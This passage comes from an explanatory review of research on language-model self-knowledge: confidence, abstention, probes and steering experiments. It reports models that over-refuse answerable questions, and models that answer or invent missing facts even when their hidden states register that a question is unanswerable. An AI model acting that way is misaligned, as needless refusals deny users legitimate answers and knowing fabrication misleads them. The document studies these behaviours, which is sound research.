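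Confidence might predict abstention only because both depend on something else, such as the topic. Kumaran and colleagues tested three rival predictors on GPT-4o. They measured fit with pseudo-R², which is 0 for a statistical model that always predicts the overall abstention rate and 1 for one that predicts perfectly.

| Predictor | How they measured it | Pseudo-R² alone |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability of the chosen option in Phase 1 | 0.106 |
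| Difficulty | Share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options shuffled, that were right | 0.019 |
| Retrievability | Similarity between the question and the Wikipedia summaries that a search found | 0.005 |
| Content of the question | Ten numbers summarising a sentence embedding | 0.017 |

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, produced by a separate small model, that represents the meaning of a text. With all the predictors in one fit, confidence had a standardized effect of 0.99, roughly ten times that of any other predictor. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence cut the odds of abstaining by almost two thirds. The overall fit was still modest, at 0.106 with confidence alone and 0.139 with all the predictors, so the predictors don't account for most of what decided whether GPT-4o abstained on a given question.

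Kumaran and colleagues treat the difficulty score as a property of the question, but it comes from 20 of GPT-4o's own runs, so it is the study's best measure of whether GPT-4o reliably knows the answer. The score added almost nothing to the fit once confidence was included. GPT-4o's abstentions were therefore much more closely related to its confidence in one answer, with the options in one particular order, than to how reliably it could pick the correct one. This counts against simple mimicry, because the order of the options does not mark a question as hard, but it is also not what one would expect from a good check of knowledge.

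The other two controls are weak. The Wikipedia search failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, which scored zero as a result. The similarity between a question and a few summaries is also a poor measure of how often the fact appeared in GPT-4o's training data. The ten embedding numbers hold only 23% of the variation in the full embedding, so many surface cues could be in the part the researchers discarded. They reply that embeddings spread information over hundreds of dimensions, and that the ten they kept capture topic, complexity and structure. But one of the ten had an effect on abstention that chance can't plausibly explain. A classifier trained on the full text of the questions would have been a stricter control.

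Gemma 3's hidden states give better evidence. Linear probes could not predict the model's confidence from its state at the end of the question, before the options appeared. Probes on its state at the last position before the answer explained 58% of the variation in confidence. So the confidence came from processing the options and could not have been guessed from the question alone.

After Kumaran and colleagues removed everything that confidence and the three rival predictors could explain, Gemma 3's internal state at the end of the question still helped to predict whether it would abstain, with an AUROC of 0.60. Its state just before the answer reached 0.75 on the same test. Something other than measured confidence strongly influences Gemma 3's abstentions, and the researchers say they don't know what it is.

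Four models answered the same questions, so the researchers could have tested whether GPT-4o's confidence predicts its abstentions better than Qwen's confidence does, but they do not report that comparison. Without it, the results do not rule out that some of the confidence reflects how plausible the options look to any model.

### Steering Gemma 3

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues used a steering vector to change Gemma 3's hidden state at the last position of the Phase 2 prompt, where the model is about to choose a number from 1 to 5. They built the vector from questions that Gemma 3 had answered correctly with the abstention option available. For each question, they computed a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The vector is the average hidden state for 25 questions with high margins minus the average for 25 with low margins.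 They scaled it to 3% of the length of the hidden state and multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2.

On 500 other questions, Gemma 3 abstained about 28% of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0% (both averaged over layers 30 to 40). The effect grew steadily with steering strength. Because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, it was not simply damaging the model.

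Steering changed Gemma 3's accuracy much less than it changed how often the model answered. Under the strongest steering towards low confidence, Gemma 3 attempted a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered towards high confidence, it attempted 93% and got 53.7% of those right. The questions it still attempted under low-confidence steering were therefore only slightly easier for it than the ones it dropped.

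The vector may not isolate confidence, because the margin used to build it includes the probability of abstaining. The probability of the best answer averaged 64% in one group of questions and 29% in the other, while the probability of abstaining averaged 12% and 27%. The vector may therefore carry confidence in the answer, a tendency to choose option 5, or a mixture. Adding a tendency to choose option 5 would increase abstention whatever the model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a steering vector should come from the same setting in which it is applied, so that it captures confidence as the model uses it when deciding. That is standard practice, but it doesn't rule out a tendency to choose option 5. Ferrando and colleagues also changed refusals, by steering features for name recognition, so a change in refusals does not by itself show that confidence was the cause.

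The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of steering's effect on abstention passed through each of two intermediate quantities. The first was the shift in probability from abstaining to the best answer. The second was the change in the decision rule, meaning how much more or less often Gemma 3 abstained at the same level of confidence. For each quantity, they multiplied steering's estimated effect on it by its estimated effect on abstention. The shift in probability accounted for 67% of the total effect and the change in the decision rule for 26%. Controlling for question difficulty raised the share for the shift in probability to 71%.

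These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Gemma 3 always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the margin fell below zero. Any steering vector that changes abstention, even one unrelated to confidence in the answers, must therefore do so by changing the margin. A more informative analysis would exclude option 5 and measure how steering changes the probabilities of the four answers relative to each other.

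### Telling the model where to draw the line

Phase 4 varied the rule for abstaining instead of the model's confidence. The prompt told the model to silently estimate, from 0 to 100, the probability that its answer was right. If the estimate was above a stated threshold, the model was to answer. Otherwise, it was to choose option 5, which meant asking an all-knowing model for help. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, which gave 11,000 decisions for GPT-4o.

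GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and at any given threshold it abstained more on questions where its Phase 1 confidence was low. A fit using only the threshold had a pseudo-R² of 0.105, and adding confidence raised it to 0.241. Threshold and confidence had standardized effects of about the same size.

GPT-4o did not follow the instruction literally. In the fitted model, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold equals 1.80 × confidence − 97.6, with both in percent. That threshold is 46% at 80% confidence and only 10% at 60% confidence. If GPT-4o had followed the instruction exactly, the threshold would have equaled its confidence in both cases. DeepSeek-V3 came close, with a threshold of 76% at 80% confidence.

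With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. With that wording, the threshold alone predicted abstention with a pseudo-R² of 0.342, and adding confidence raised it only to 0.368, so Gemma 3's abstentions depended mostly on the threshold stated in the prompt.

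The models in the study were instructed to abstain when unsure, whereas a chat assistant that says "I don't know" usually has no such instruction. The results could therefore show only that models follow the prompt. Phase 4 partly answers this objection, because an instruction can set how often a model abstains but not which of 1,000 questions it abstains on, and GPT-4o's choices followed its earlier confidence.

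Kumaran later tried a neutral prompt without the warning, in which the model saw its own answer and then decided whether to show it to a user or abstain. GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 72.2% to 34.6%, but it still withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so the warning had not created that pattern. However, both prompts list abstaining as an option the model can choose with a single token, so neither experiment shows that a refusal in ordinary conversation, in the model's own words, has the same cause.

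### When a low probability is not ignorance

A token's probability can be low because the question has several good answers or is oddly worded, even when the model has the relevant knowledge. A model can also assign very high probability to a false claim about a famous subject.

Multiple choice mostly avoids the problem of several right answers, because only one option is correct and the model replies with a number. But silly wrong options would raise a model's confidence without adding to its knowledge. For example, a model can rule out Golden Gate without knowing anything about the Frank Rosenblatt Award. To account for odd wording, Kumaran and colleagues rely on their difficulty score, which should be low for ambiguous questions because GPT-4o would get them wrong in many of the 20 runs. The score would not change, however, if odd wording lowered an answer's probability but left it the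 most likely option.

The link between confidence and abstention also has a simpler possible explanation. If option 5 gets the same score on every question, the model would choose option 5, and so abstain, whenever its best answer scores lower than that, without any part of the model assessing its confidence. This would still be a kind of self-knowledge if the answers' scores depend on whether the model has the fact.

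Kumaran and colleagues accept that their results on token probabilities fit an account like this one. They point out that the relative probabilities of the four answers changed more between the phases when a model abstained than when it answered, and interpret this as a sign that the model had reassessed the options. But answers that were unstable to begin with would produce the same pattern. Their main argument against the simpler account uses a second measure of confidence.

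### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated, or verbal, confidence is how sure a model says it is when asked. After Phase 1, the researchers showed each model the question and its own answer, and asked it to pick one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These labels only weakly predicted whether GPT-4o was right (AUROC 0.55). Yet adding them to a fit that already included the token probabilities and the rival predictors raised pseudo-R² for Phase 2 abstention from 0.153 to 0.215. The other three models showed the same pattern. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that abstention draws on a separate evaluation of the answer as well as on the probabilities that produced it.

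Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked inside Gemma 3 for signs that it evaluates its own answers, mostly using open-ended trivia questions. Their prompt contained the question, Gemma 3's answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. Attention only carries information forwards, so the hidden state at the line break cannot reflect the request. If that state contains a rating, Gemma 3 must have assessed its answer before processing the request.

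Several experiments suggest that it does. Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the end of the prompt, where the model states its rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect. The researchers also copied the state at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, and the rating fell. The reverse swap raised it, while swaps between questions with similar ratings had no such effect.

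They then blocked attention between chosen positions. Blocking direct attention from the end of the prompt to the question or the answer changed only about 10% of confidence ratings, no more than in a control. Blocking it to the line break changed about 21%, but only with a short prompt. With the longer prompt, the information probably reached the end through other tokens. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal state at the line break explained 38%, so the rating reflects more than how probable the words were.

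The most important result for refusals is that steering, patching and ablation at the position just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. The confidence assessment forms only after the model has produced an answer, so it can't have caused a refusal that opens with "I don't know" unless the model first drafted an answer in its reasoning.

Kumaran then asked what a model's stated confidence reflects, using the design in which the model sees its own answer before deciding whether to commit to it. These results are for SimpleQA with the cautious prompt. In each pair of AUROCs, the first shows how well the measure predicts abstaining, and the second shows how well it predicts whether the answer is right.

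| Model | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 85% | 0.71, 0.58 | 0.84, 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 75% | 0.79, 0.56 | 0.77, 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 17% | 0.80, 0.52 | 0.62, 0.66 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 13% | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.67, 0.73 |

The newer Gemma 4's stated confidence predicted well whether it would withhold an answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. Its decisions to withhold tracked correctness hardly better, since it withheld 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones. It was more selective on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic questions with ten options each, where it withheld 2% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones.

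The gap also appears in newer models and in models that reason step by step. Across eight models, including four that reason step by step, such as Gemini 3 Flash, stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average. Token probability showed no reliable difference between the two.

Part of this gap could come from a simple cutoff rule. If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below some threshold, stated confidence will predict abstention perfectly, even if it is only a noisy estimate of whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran takes this as evidence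 of a separate signal of readiness to commit to an answer. But the result would be the same if a mistaken judgement of correctness affected both the stated confidence and the decision to abstain.

Gemma 4's decision whether to abstain could be predicted from its hidden states before any mention of abstaining. At the token after the model's answer, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and the correctness of the answer with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53.

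Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 with vectors built from these earlier states, when the model had not yet seen an option to abstain. This avoids the most obvious flaw in the Gemma 3 experiment. One vector separated high from low stated confidence, the other did the same for token probability, and Kumaran removed the part they shared from both. Steering towards low stated confidence increased abstention, and steering with the token-probability vector also changed it. The first result is hard to interpret because the state after the answer already contains most of the information about whether the model will abstain, and a vector built from that state may include it. The second is better evidence for self-knowledge because token probability tracks correctness more closely than stated confidence does.

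## Predicting a model's errors from the question or from another model

Kumaran's probe on Gemma 4's hidden states did somewhat better than chance at predicting whether the model's answer was right. Other researchers have reported AUROCs above 0.80 for similar probes on factual questions, and have often treated such scores as evidence that a model knows whether it has a fact. Because a probe may be detecting the topic of the question instead, its score needs to be compared with that of a control predictor that has no access to the model.

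The outside predictor can be a classifier that reads only the text of the question, or a probe on the hidden states of a different language model. Researchers have tried both, and each achieves most of the original probe's score.

### Subtracting what the question gives away

Seo and colleagues call their control the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They compute it in four steps.

1. They put factual questions to LLaMA-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and mark each answer right or wrong.
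2. They record the hidden state at the point where the answer is about to begin, and train a small neural network to predict the mark from it. The network has three layers, so it can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss.
3. They run the same questions through sBERT, a text encoder that produces sentence embeddings. They train a second network of the same design to predict LLaMA's marks from the embeddings.
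4. The second network's score is the AQE. They subtract it from the first network's score and treat the remainder as the contribution of model-side information.

The text encoder has 22.7 million parameters, about 1/350 as many as LLaMA. Seo and colleagues assume that it is big enough to recognise a question's topic and format but too small to store many facts. If so, its embeddings carry almost no information about which facts LLaMA stores.

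They applied the method to ParaRel, a set of about 25,000 simple questions on 31 topics, such as the field a person worked in. The network given LLaMA's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.888 and the question-only network had 0.826, a remainder of 0.062. When they trained both networks on 15 of the topics and tested them on the other 16, the hidden-state network fell to 0.703 and the question-only network to 0.576, so the remainder rose to 0.128. Much of the hidden-state network's first score had therefore depended on seeing the same topics in training.

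Seo and colleagues trace the question-only score to several shortcuts, including the question's topic. LLaMA answers nearly every question correctly on some ParaRel topics and nearly every question incorrectly on others. A network that relies on topic will still fail on exceptions. For example, if a model is weak on history but can answer questions about Abraham Lincoln well, the network will wrongly predict errors on those questions.

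The format of a question is another shortcut for predicting errors. Mintaka is a set of 20,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about eight subjects, including films, sports and politics. LLaMA correctly answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions, 55% of those asking for a named thing, such as a person or place, and 40% of those asking for a number. Questions such as "How old is Barack Obama?" are also predictably hard, because the right answer changes over time.

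Incomplete labels let a network score well at predicting LLaMA's errors without learning anything about what LLaMA knows. For example, ParaRel accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so it counts "mathematics" as an error. Because many people have worked in more than one field, the network can learn to predict "wrong" for questions about a person's field. Mintaka's questions mostly avoid the problem by including details that leave only one possible answer.

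These shortcuts also matter for refusal training. Seo and colleagues took their version of ParaRel from the R-Tuning study, which used older models than LLaMA-3-8B. If the question text alone predicts those models' errors about as well, a model could learn most of what R-Tuning teaches on ParaRel by imitating refusals.

How well the question text alone predicts errors varies a lot between datasets. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of small models that check their own answers, reports that a classifier reading only the question predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The same kind of classifier reached 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.74 on MedQA would therefore be good evidence that it uses information from the model beyond the question text, while the same score on BBH would only match the question-only classifier.

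### Problems with the subtraction

The table compares the two networks on ParaRel and Mintaka. The last column gives the difference between their scores as a fraction of the largest possible difference, which is a perfect score of 1.0 minus the question-only score.

| Test | LLaMA's hidden states | Question only | Difference | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same topics | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 | 35% |
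| ParaRel, new topics | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 | 30% |
| Mintaka, all questions | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 | 31% |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or number questions | 0.757 | 0.641 | 0.116 | 32% |
| Mintaka, the same and with new topics | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 | 29% |

(The paper prints 0.085 as the difference for all Mintaka questions, but its own two AUROCs differ by 0.104.)

Seo and colleagues conclude that a network makes more use of model-side information once the shortcuts stop working, because the remainder is larger on the cleaned-up tests. The last column suggests that the remainder is larger because a lower question-only score leaves more room for improvement. A perfect probe can add only 0.174 to a question-only score of 0.826, but it can add 0.424 to a score of 0.576. As a share of the possible gain, the contribution of LLaMA's hidden states hardly changes, and on ParaRel it falls slightly.

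The underlying difficulty is that the method assumes the two contributions add up:

AUROC of the probe ≈ AUROC from the question + AUROC from the model's knowledge

The difference between the two AUROCs is a useful measure of how much a probe gains from access to the model's internal states when the question is already available, but it doesn't measure how much self-knowledge the model has, because AUROCs aren't additive. If a model had a flawless internal check of its own knowledge, a probe that read only this check would score 1.0 on ParaRel without using the topic, yet the subtraction would attribute 0.174 to the model and the rest to the question.

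A different assumption can reverse the trend. If the question and the model's knowledge each supply an independent score with a bell-shaped distribution, their values of *z*² add up. Here *z* is the point on a standard bell curve where the share of the area to the left equals the AUROC. For ParaRel with familiar topics, *z*² is 1.47 for the probe and 0.88 for the question. The difference of 0.59 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78 for the model's knowledge alone. The same calculation gives about 0.69 for new topics, so the model's knowledge would contribute less there.

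Another test by Seo and colleagues also counts against a clean split between question and model. They asked LLaMA for written explanations of about 15,000 subjects, such as the Battle of Gettysburg. The remainder, which the subtraction attributes to the model, fell from 0.153 to 0.067 when the topics were new, so over half of it did not carry over to other topics.

The method also assumes that the small encoder catches every cue in the text, since any cue it misses counts as self-knowledge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much the result depends on which text classifier the hidden states are compared with. The study tried to predict whether a model that runs the same layers several times would answer correctly, using the first 48 tokens of replies that had not yet stated an answer. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with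 0.515 for simple surface features. A classifier that counted words in the same text reached 0.641, which roughly halves the probe's advantage. A fine-tuned language model predicted better than the word counts, and the study concludes that across questions the hidden states do not beat every classifier that uses only the visible text. The replies included only 45 wrong answers, so all these figures are rough.

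A bigger text encoder isn't a simple remedy, because it would also hold more facts. It might recognise many of the same famous names as LLaMA, so subtracting its score could remove some of the self-knowledge the researcher wants to measure.

Seo and colleagues also tested a cruder signal, the probabilities of LLaMA's most likely first tokens after telling the model to answer in one word. On familiar ParaRel topics this scored 0.692, far below the hidden-state network. But it beat the network on new topics, both in ParaRel (0.731 against 0.703) and in Mintaka (0.755 against 0.728). A single number can encode little about a topic, so a predictor that uses it has fewer shortcuts to learn. Without the one-word instruction, the score on new ParaRel topics was only 0.595.

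### Probing one model to predict another

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used other language models as the outside predictors. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, taking hidden states from the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. They fitted four linear probes to predict which questions Llama would get right, one each on the states of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, which represents text but doesn't answer questions. They repeated this for Qwen and Gemma, and measured how much better each model's own probe did than the best outside one.

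Across all the factual questions, Llama's and Qwen's own states were no better at predicting their errors than another model's states. Gemma's own states had an advantage of about 0.02 in AUROC, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' errors, so Gemma's representations seem to be more informative in general. Even the embedding model came close to the models' own probes.

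This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks. Ashuach and colleagues point out that the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. If Gemma's hidden state indicates whether Gemma has a fact, on most questions it will also indicate whether Llama has it, since they learned much the same things. Gemma's states could therefore predict Llama's errors as well as Llama's own states do, even if both models had an excellent check on their own knowledge.

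They therefore looked only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On TriviaQA, this left between 1,588 and 2,320 of 10,000 questions, depending on the pair. Probes on a model's own states now did better than the best outside probe in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, and closed about 5% of the gap between that probe and a perfect score. Networks with a hidden layer gave the same pattern as linear probes.

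This advantage did not appear in mathematics. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, the outside states were usually better, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a maths problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect. Timing may also matter, because these models solve a problem by writing out the steps, and at the end of the question they have not written any.

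The advantage on facts was near zero in the early layers, appeared around layers 10 to 15, and generally grew from there. One would expect this if the advantage came from looking up facts, because the early layers mostly process the wording.

### A handicap for the outside probe

The disagreement test puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Suppose again that Gemma's state shows whether Gemma has the fact, and that Gemma and Llama agree on 800 of 1,000 questions. A probe that predicts Llama's marks from Gemma's states will learn to predict the same mark for Llama as for Gemma, because that is correct on the 800 questions. On the other 200, which make up the whole test, this rule is always wrong. Llama's own probe doesn't learn this rule, so it could score higher even if Llama's state contained only the topic of the question.

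The gap still suggests that at least one model in each pair has a model-specific signal, because the two probes should perform the same if neither model had any information of its own and both represented the question equally well. But the gap doesn't show which model has the signal, and it makes the signal look stronger than it is.

Refitting the probes on the disagreement questions would not help, because an outside probe could then learn to treat Gemma's success as a sign of Llama's failure, a rule that is always right on those questions. Ashuach and colleagues avoided refitting for this reason. They also respond to the objection that the disagreement questions are simply harder and less typical. They argue that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the outside probes' accuracy fell much further. However, the handicap would also make the outside probes fall further,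 so this result does not rule it out.

The AUROC of a model's own probe on the disagreement questions is a fairer measure, because it doesn't depend on the outside probe. General difficulty can't help much on these questions, since exactly one of the two models got each one right. In a version of the experiment that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, the published differences and percentages imply AUROCs for the three original models of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 averaged over layers, and about 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer. These probes therefore found only a weak model-specific signal, and part of it could come from each model's stronger and weaker topics.

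Much of the signal the probes use may not concern the particular fact either. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns, ran it through the model, and fitted new probes to predict whether the model had answered the original question correctly. On the factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance. The new sentences leave out most of the question, though the nouns can hint at what it asks. A model could therefore produce much of this signal by recognising the names without checking for the fact.

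### Language models trained to predict correctness

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned whole language models as predictors, which gives them far more capacity than a linear probe. In one experiment, the predictor saw a question from MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and estimated the chance that a particular model would get it right, without seeing that model's answer. Each predictor trained on about 10,000 marked questions. These are the AUROCs for two large models predicting their own correctness and each other's.

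| Predictor | Predicting Qwen2.5-72B | Predicting Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted Llama's errors slightly better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction here or in their other comparisons and concluded that models have little or no special information about their own correctness.

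However, Qwen may just be the better learner. Averaging over both targets removes that difference. The models average 0.755 when predicting themselves and 0.743 when predicting each other, an advantage of about 0.013. The earlier experiment with two 12-billion-parameter Anthropic models gave the same figure. Two pairs of smaller models in Xiao and colleagues' results give advantages of 0.009 and 0.005. All three figures are positive but no larger than the noise. The paper reports Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself twice, with AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.730.

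These results don't really contradict *Masked by Consensus*. Xiao and colleagues tested on all questions, including those where models agree, which can hide a small advantage. MMLU also mixes recall with calculation, and *Masked by Consensus* found no advantage on calculation. Both studies are compatible with a small model-specific signal, but neither supports a large one.

Other models predicted errors much better when they could also see the answer. Qwen predicted Llama's errors with an AUROC of 0.875, against 0.788 for Llama itself. Qwen is the more accurate of the two on MMLU, so it can often detect a wrong answer because it can produce the right one. Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. The general predictor had about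 eight times as many examples, which could explain some of the gain, but most of those examples were about other models. A developer who only wants to catch wrong answers may do best by using a different model to judge them.

Researchers have made similar comparisons for other kinds of behaviour to test for privileged access, meaning information about a model that only that model can use. They train a model and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour, then see which predicts that behaviour better. The results are mixed. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found that Llama 70B predicted simple properties of its own replies, such as the second letter, with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% when GPT-4o predicted them. Llama had no advantage in predicting whether a user's doubts would change its answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*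 (2025) reports that Llama needed fewer examples to learn to describe its own internal features than Qwen needed to describe Llama's. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which used no such training, found that models' explanations of their own decisions were slightly more useful for predicting their behaviour than other models' explanations were. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent self-advantage.

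### Errors are not refusals

All the probes and predictors for factual questions were meant to predict whether an answer would be right, not whether the model would decline to answer. The Bielik models show that a model's refusals can differ greatly from what a readable signal inside it would suggest.

The question-only scores are more directly relevant to refusal because they show how well a model could do by only imitating refusals. A model that refused ParaRel questions based on their text alone could rank its own errors with an AUROC of about 0.83. Its refusals would look well informed on a benchmark with familiar topics but would be little better than chance on new ones, so a developer who tested only familiar topics would miss the problem.

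The disagreement results bear on the opposite possibility, that refusals depend on self-knowledge. On questions that only one of two models can answer, the signal at the end of the question was barely better than chance, so a refusal based only on that signal would often be wrong. The model might have better information that simple probes can't extract, or its confidence might form only once it starts processing possible answers, as Gemma 3's did in the multiple-choice experiments.

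Kazei applied the same kind of control to refusals in Qwen3-1.7B and found that hidden states improved predictions of refusals more than predictions of correctness. That alone doesn't favour self-knowledge over imitation, because the hidden state just before a reply carries information about whether the model will refuse, whatever the cause of the refusal.

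## Models that register an unanswerable question and answer it anyway

A model's hidden state can also contain a good reason to refuse that barely affects the reply. A 2026 experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 32-layer chat model, on the 3,369 questions in SelfAware. About 2,340 are answerable and come from trivia collections and similar sources. The other 1,030 or so have no definite answer, for instance because they are philosophical or a matter of taste.

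For each layer, a linear probe was trained to tell the two kinds of question apart from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. At layer 15, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) was 97.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Another language model classified each of Llama's replies as an answer or an abstention. Llama abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

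The score in the table is the position of the layer-15 hidden states on a line from unanswerable questions (negative) to answerable ones (positive).

| Question | Llama's reply | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Abstained | 252 | −1.47 |
| Unanswerable | Answered | 780 | −1.82 |
| Answerable | Abstained | 641 | +1.56 |
| Answerable | Answered | 1,696 | +1.43 |

Llama abstained slightly more often on the answerable questions (27.4%) than on the unanswerable ones. If this signal controlled abstention, it would have done the opposite. Among the unanswerable questions, the ones it answered also lay a little further toward the unanswerable side than the ones it declined.

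The 24.4% may make Llama look worse than it was. Sensible replies to philosophical questions often set out several views, but the judge had to count each reply as either an answer or an abstention. The judge was a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, and the check by hand covered 15 replies. The experiment also counted all 641 abstentions on answerable questions as excessive caution without testing whether Llama knew the answers, so some may have been justified ignorance refusals.

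### What the wording gives away

The experiment did not compare its probe with a classifier that uses only the question's text. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, made that comparison on samples of SelfAware. A classifier that only counted words separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87, while probes on the hidden states of five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.97 to 0.99. So most of what the Llama probe detected can be predicted from the text alone, and a better text classifier might come closer to the probes' scores. Word counts work well on SelfAware because its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and differ in vocabulary and subject.

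Wagner repeated the test on CREPE, a set of questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. In CREPE, the questions with and without false assumptions come from the same forum's users. The score from word counts fell to 0.59, while the scores from hidden states ranged from 0.69 to 0.78. The models therefore represent something about answerability beyond vocabulary, but far more weakly than the SelfAware scores suggest.

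### Does the signal affect the reply?

The Llama experiment changed nothing inside the model, so it can't show whether the signal had no effect on Llama's answers or was outweighed by something else. Earlier work had changed models internally. The finding goes back to *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which tested three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters on questions paired with a passage that might not contain the answer. The paper scored detection by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector catches most of the unanswerable questions and raises few false alarms.

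With an ordinary prompt, the models' replies scored between 6 and 46, because the models usually answered unanswerable questions anyway. Linear probes on the last layer scored between 75 and 90. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that a question might be unanswerable raised the reply scores to between 54 and 92 but barely changed most of the probe scores. The models therefore already represented whether a question was answerable under the ordinary prompt, though their replies usually didn't reflect it.

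Slobodkin and colleagues then erased from one model's hidden state everything that a linear probe could use to recognise an unanswerable question. The F1 of its replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The signal therefore had some influence on the replies, though the erasure also lowered the model's accuracy on answerable questions by about five points.

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), Lavi, Milo and Geva steered Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model in the 2026 experiment. The questions again came with a passage. The steering direction was the average hidden state for unanswerable questions minus the average for answerable ones. Adding it made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it cut these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%.

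This shows that the direction can cause abstention, but Lavi and colleagues had selected it partly for that effect. They computed a candidate direction for each layer and position, and kept the one that most raised the probability of the word "unanswerable", which the prompt had told the models to use. The nearly equal rates under strong steering suggest that the direction triggers abstention in general. But it also detected unanswerable questions in SelfAware, with an F1 of 71 to 79 after they reset the threshold.

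An experiment by Wagner provides the best evidence that Llama 3.1 8B leaves useful information unused. Wagner tested the model on 120 CREPE questions with false assumptions and 120 sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, Llama never explicitly challenged a false assumption. When told to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the questions that had one, but also 57% of the sound questions, claiming, for example, that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

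Wagner then used a probe on Llama's hidden states to choose which 35% of the questions came with the instruction. Llama challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions, compared with 26% and 20% when a random 35% came with the instruction. The probe had extracted a distinction between the two kinds of question that Llama failed to apply when it followed the instruction without the probe.

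### Unsolvable mathematics problems

Models that reason step by step have more opportunity to detect a defective question, but they often fail to act on what they detect. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. One problem requires evaluating an expression that contains ⊗ but doesn't define the operation. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved.

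The models did so on 16.9% to 54.2% of the unsolvable problems. On the rest, they either invented the missing information and answered, or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit. The weakest model, a version of Llama 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, invented information on 28% of the problems and ran out of tokens on 55%.

To find out whether the models had noticed the defect, Liu and colleagues interrupted their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it could correctly answer "I don't know" when interrupted. The models could also usually explain the defect when asked why the problem was unanswerable. But that question reveals that there is a defect, so a correct explanation does not prove that the model had already found it.

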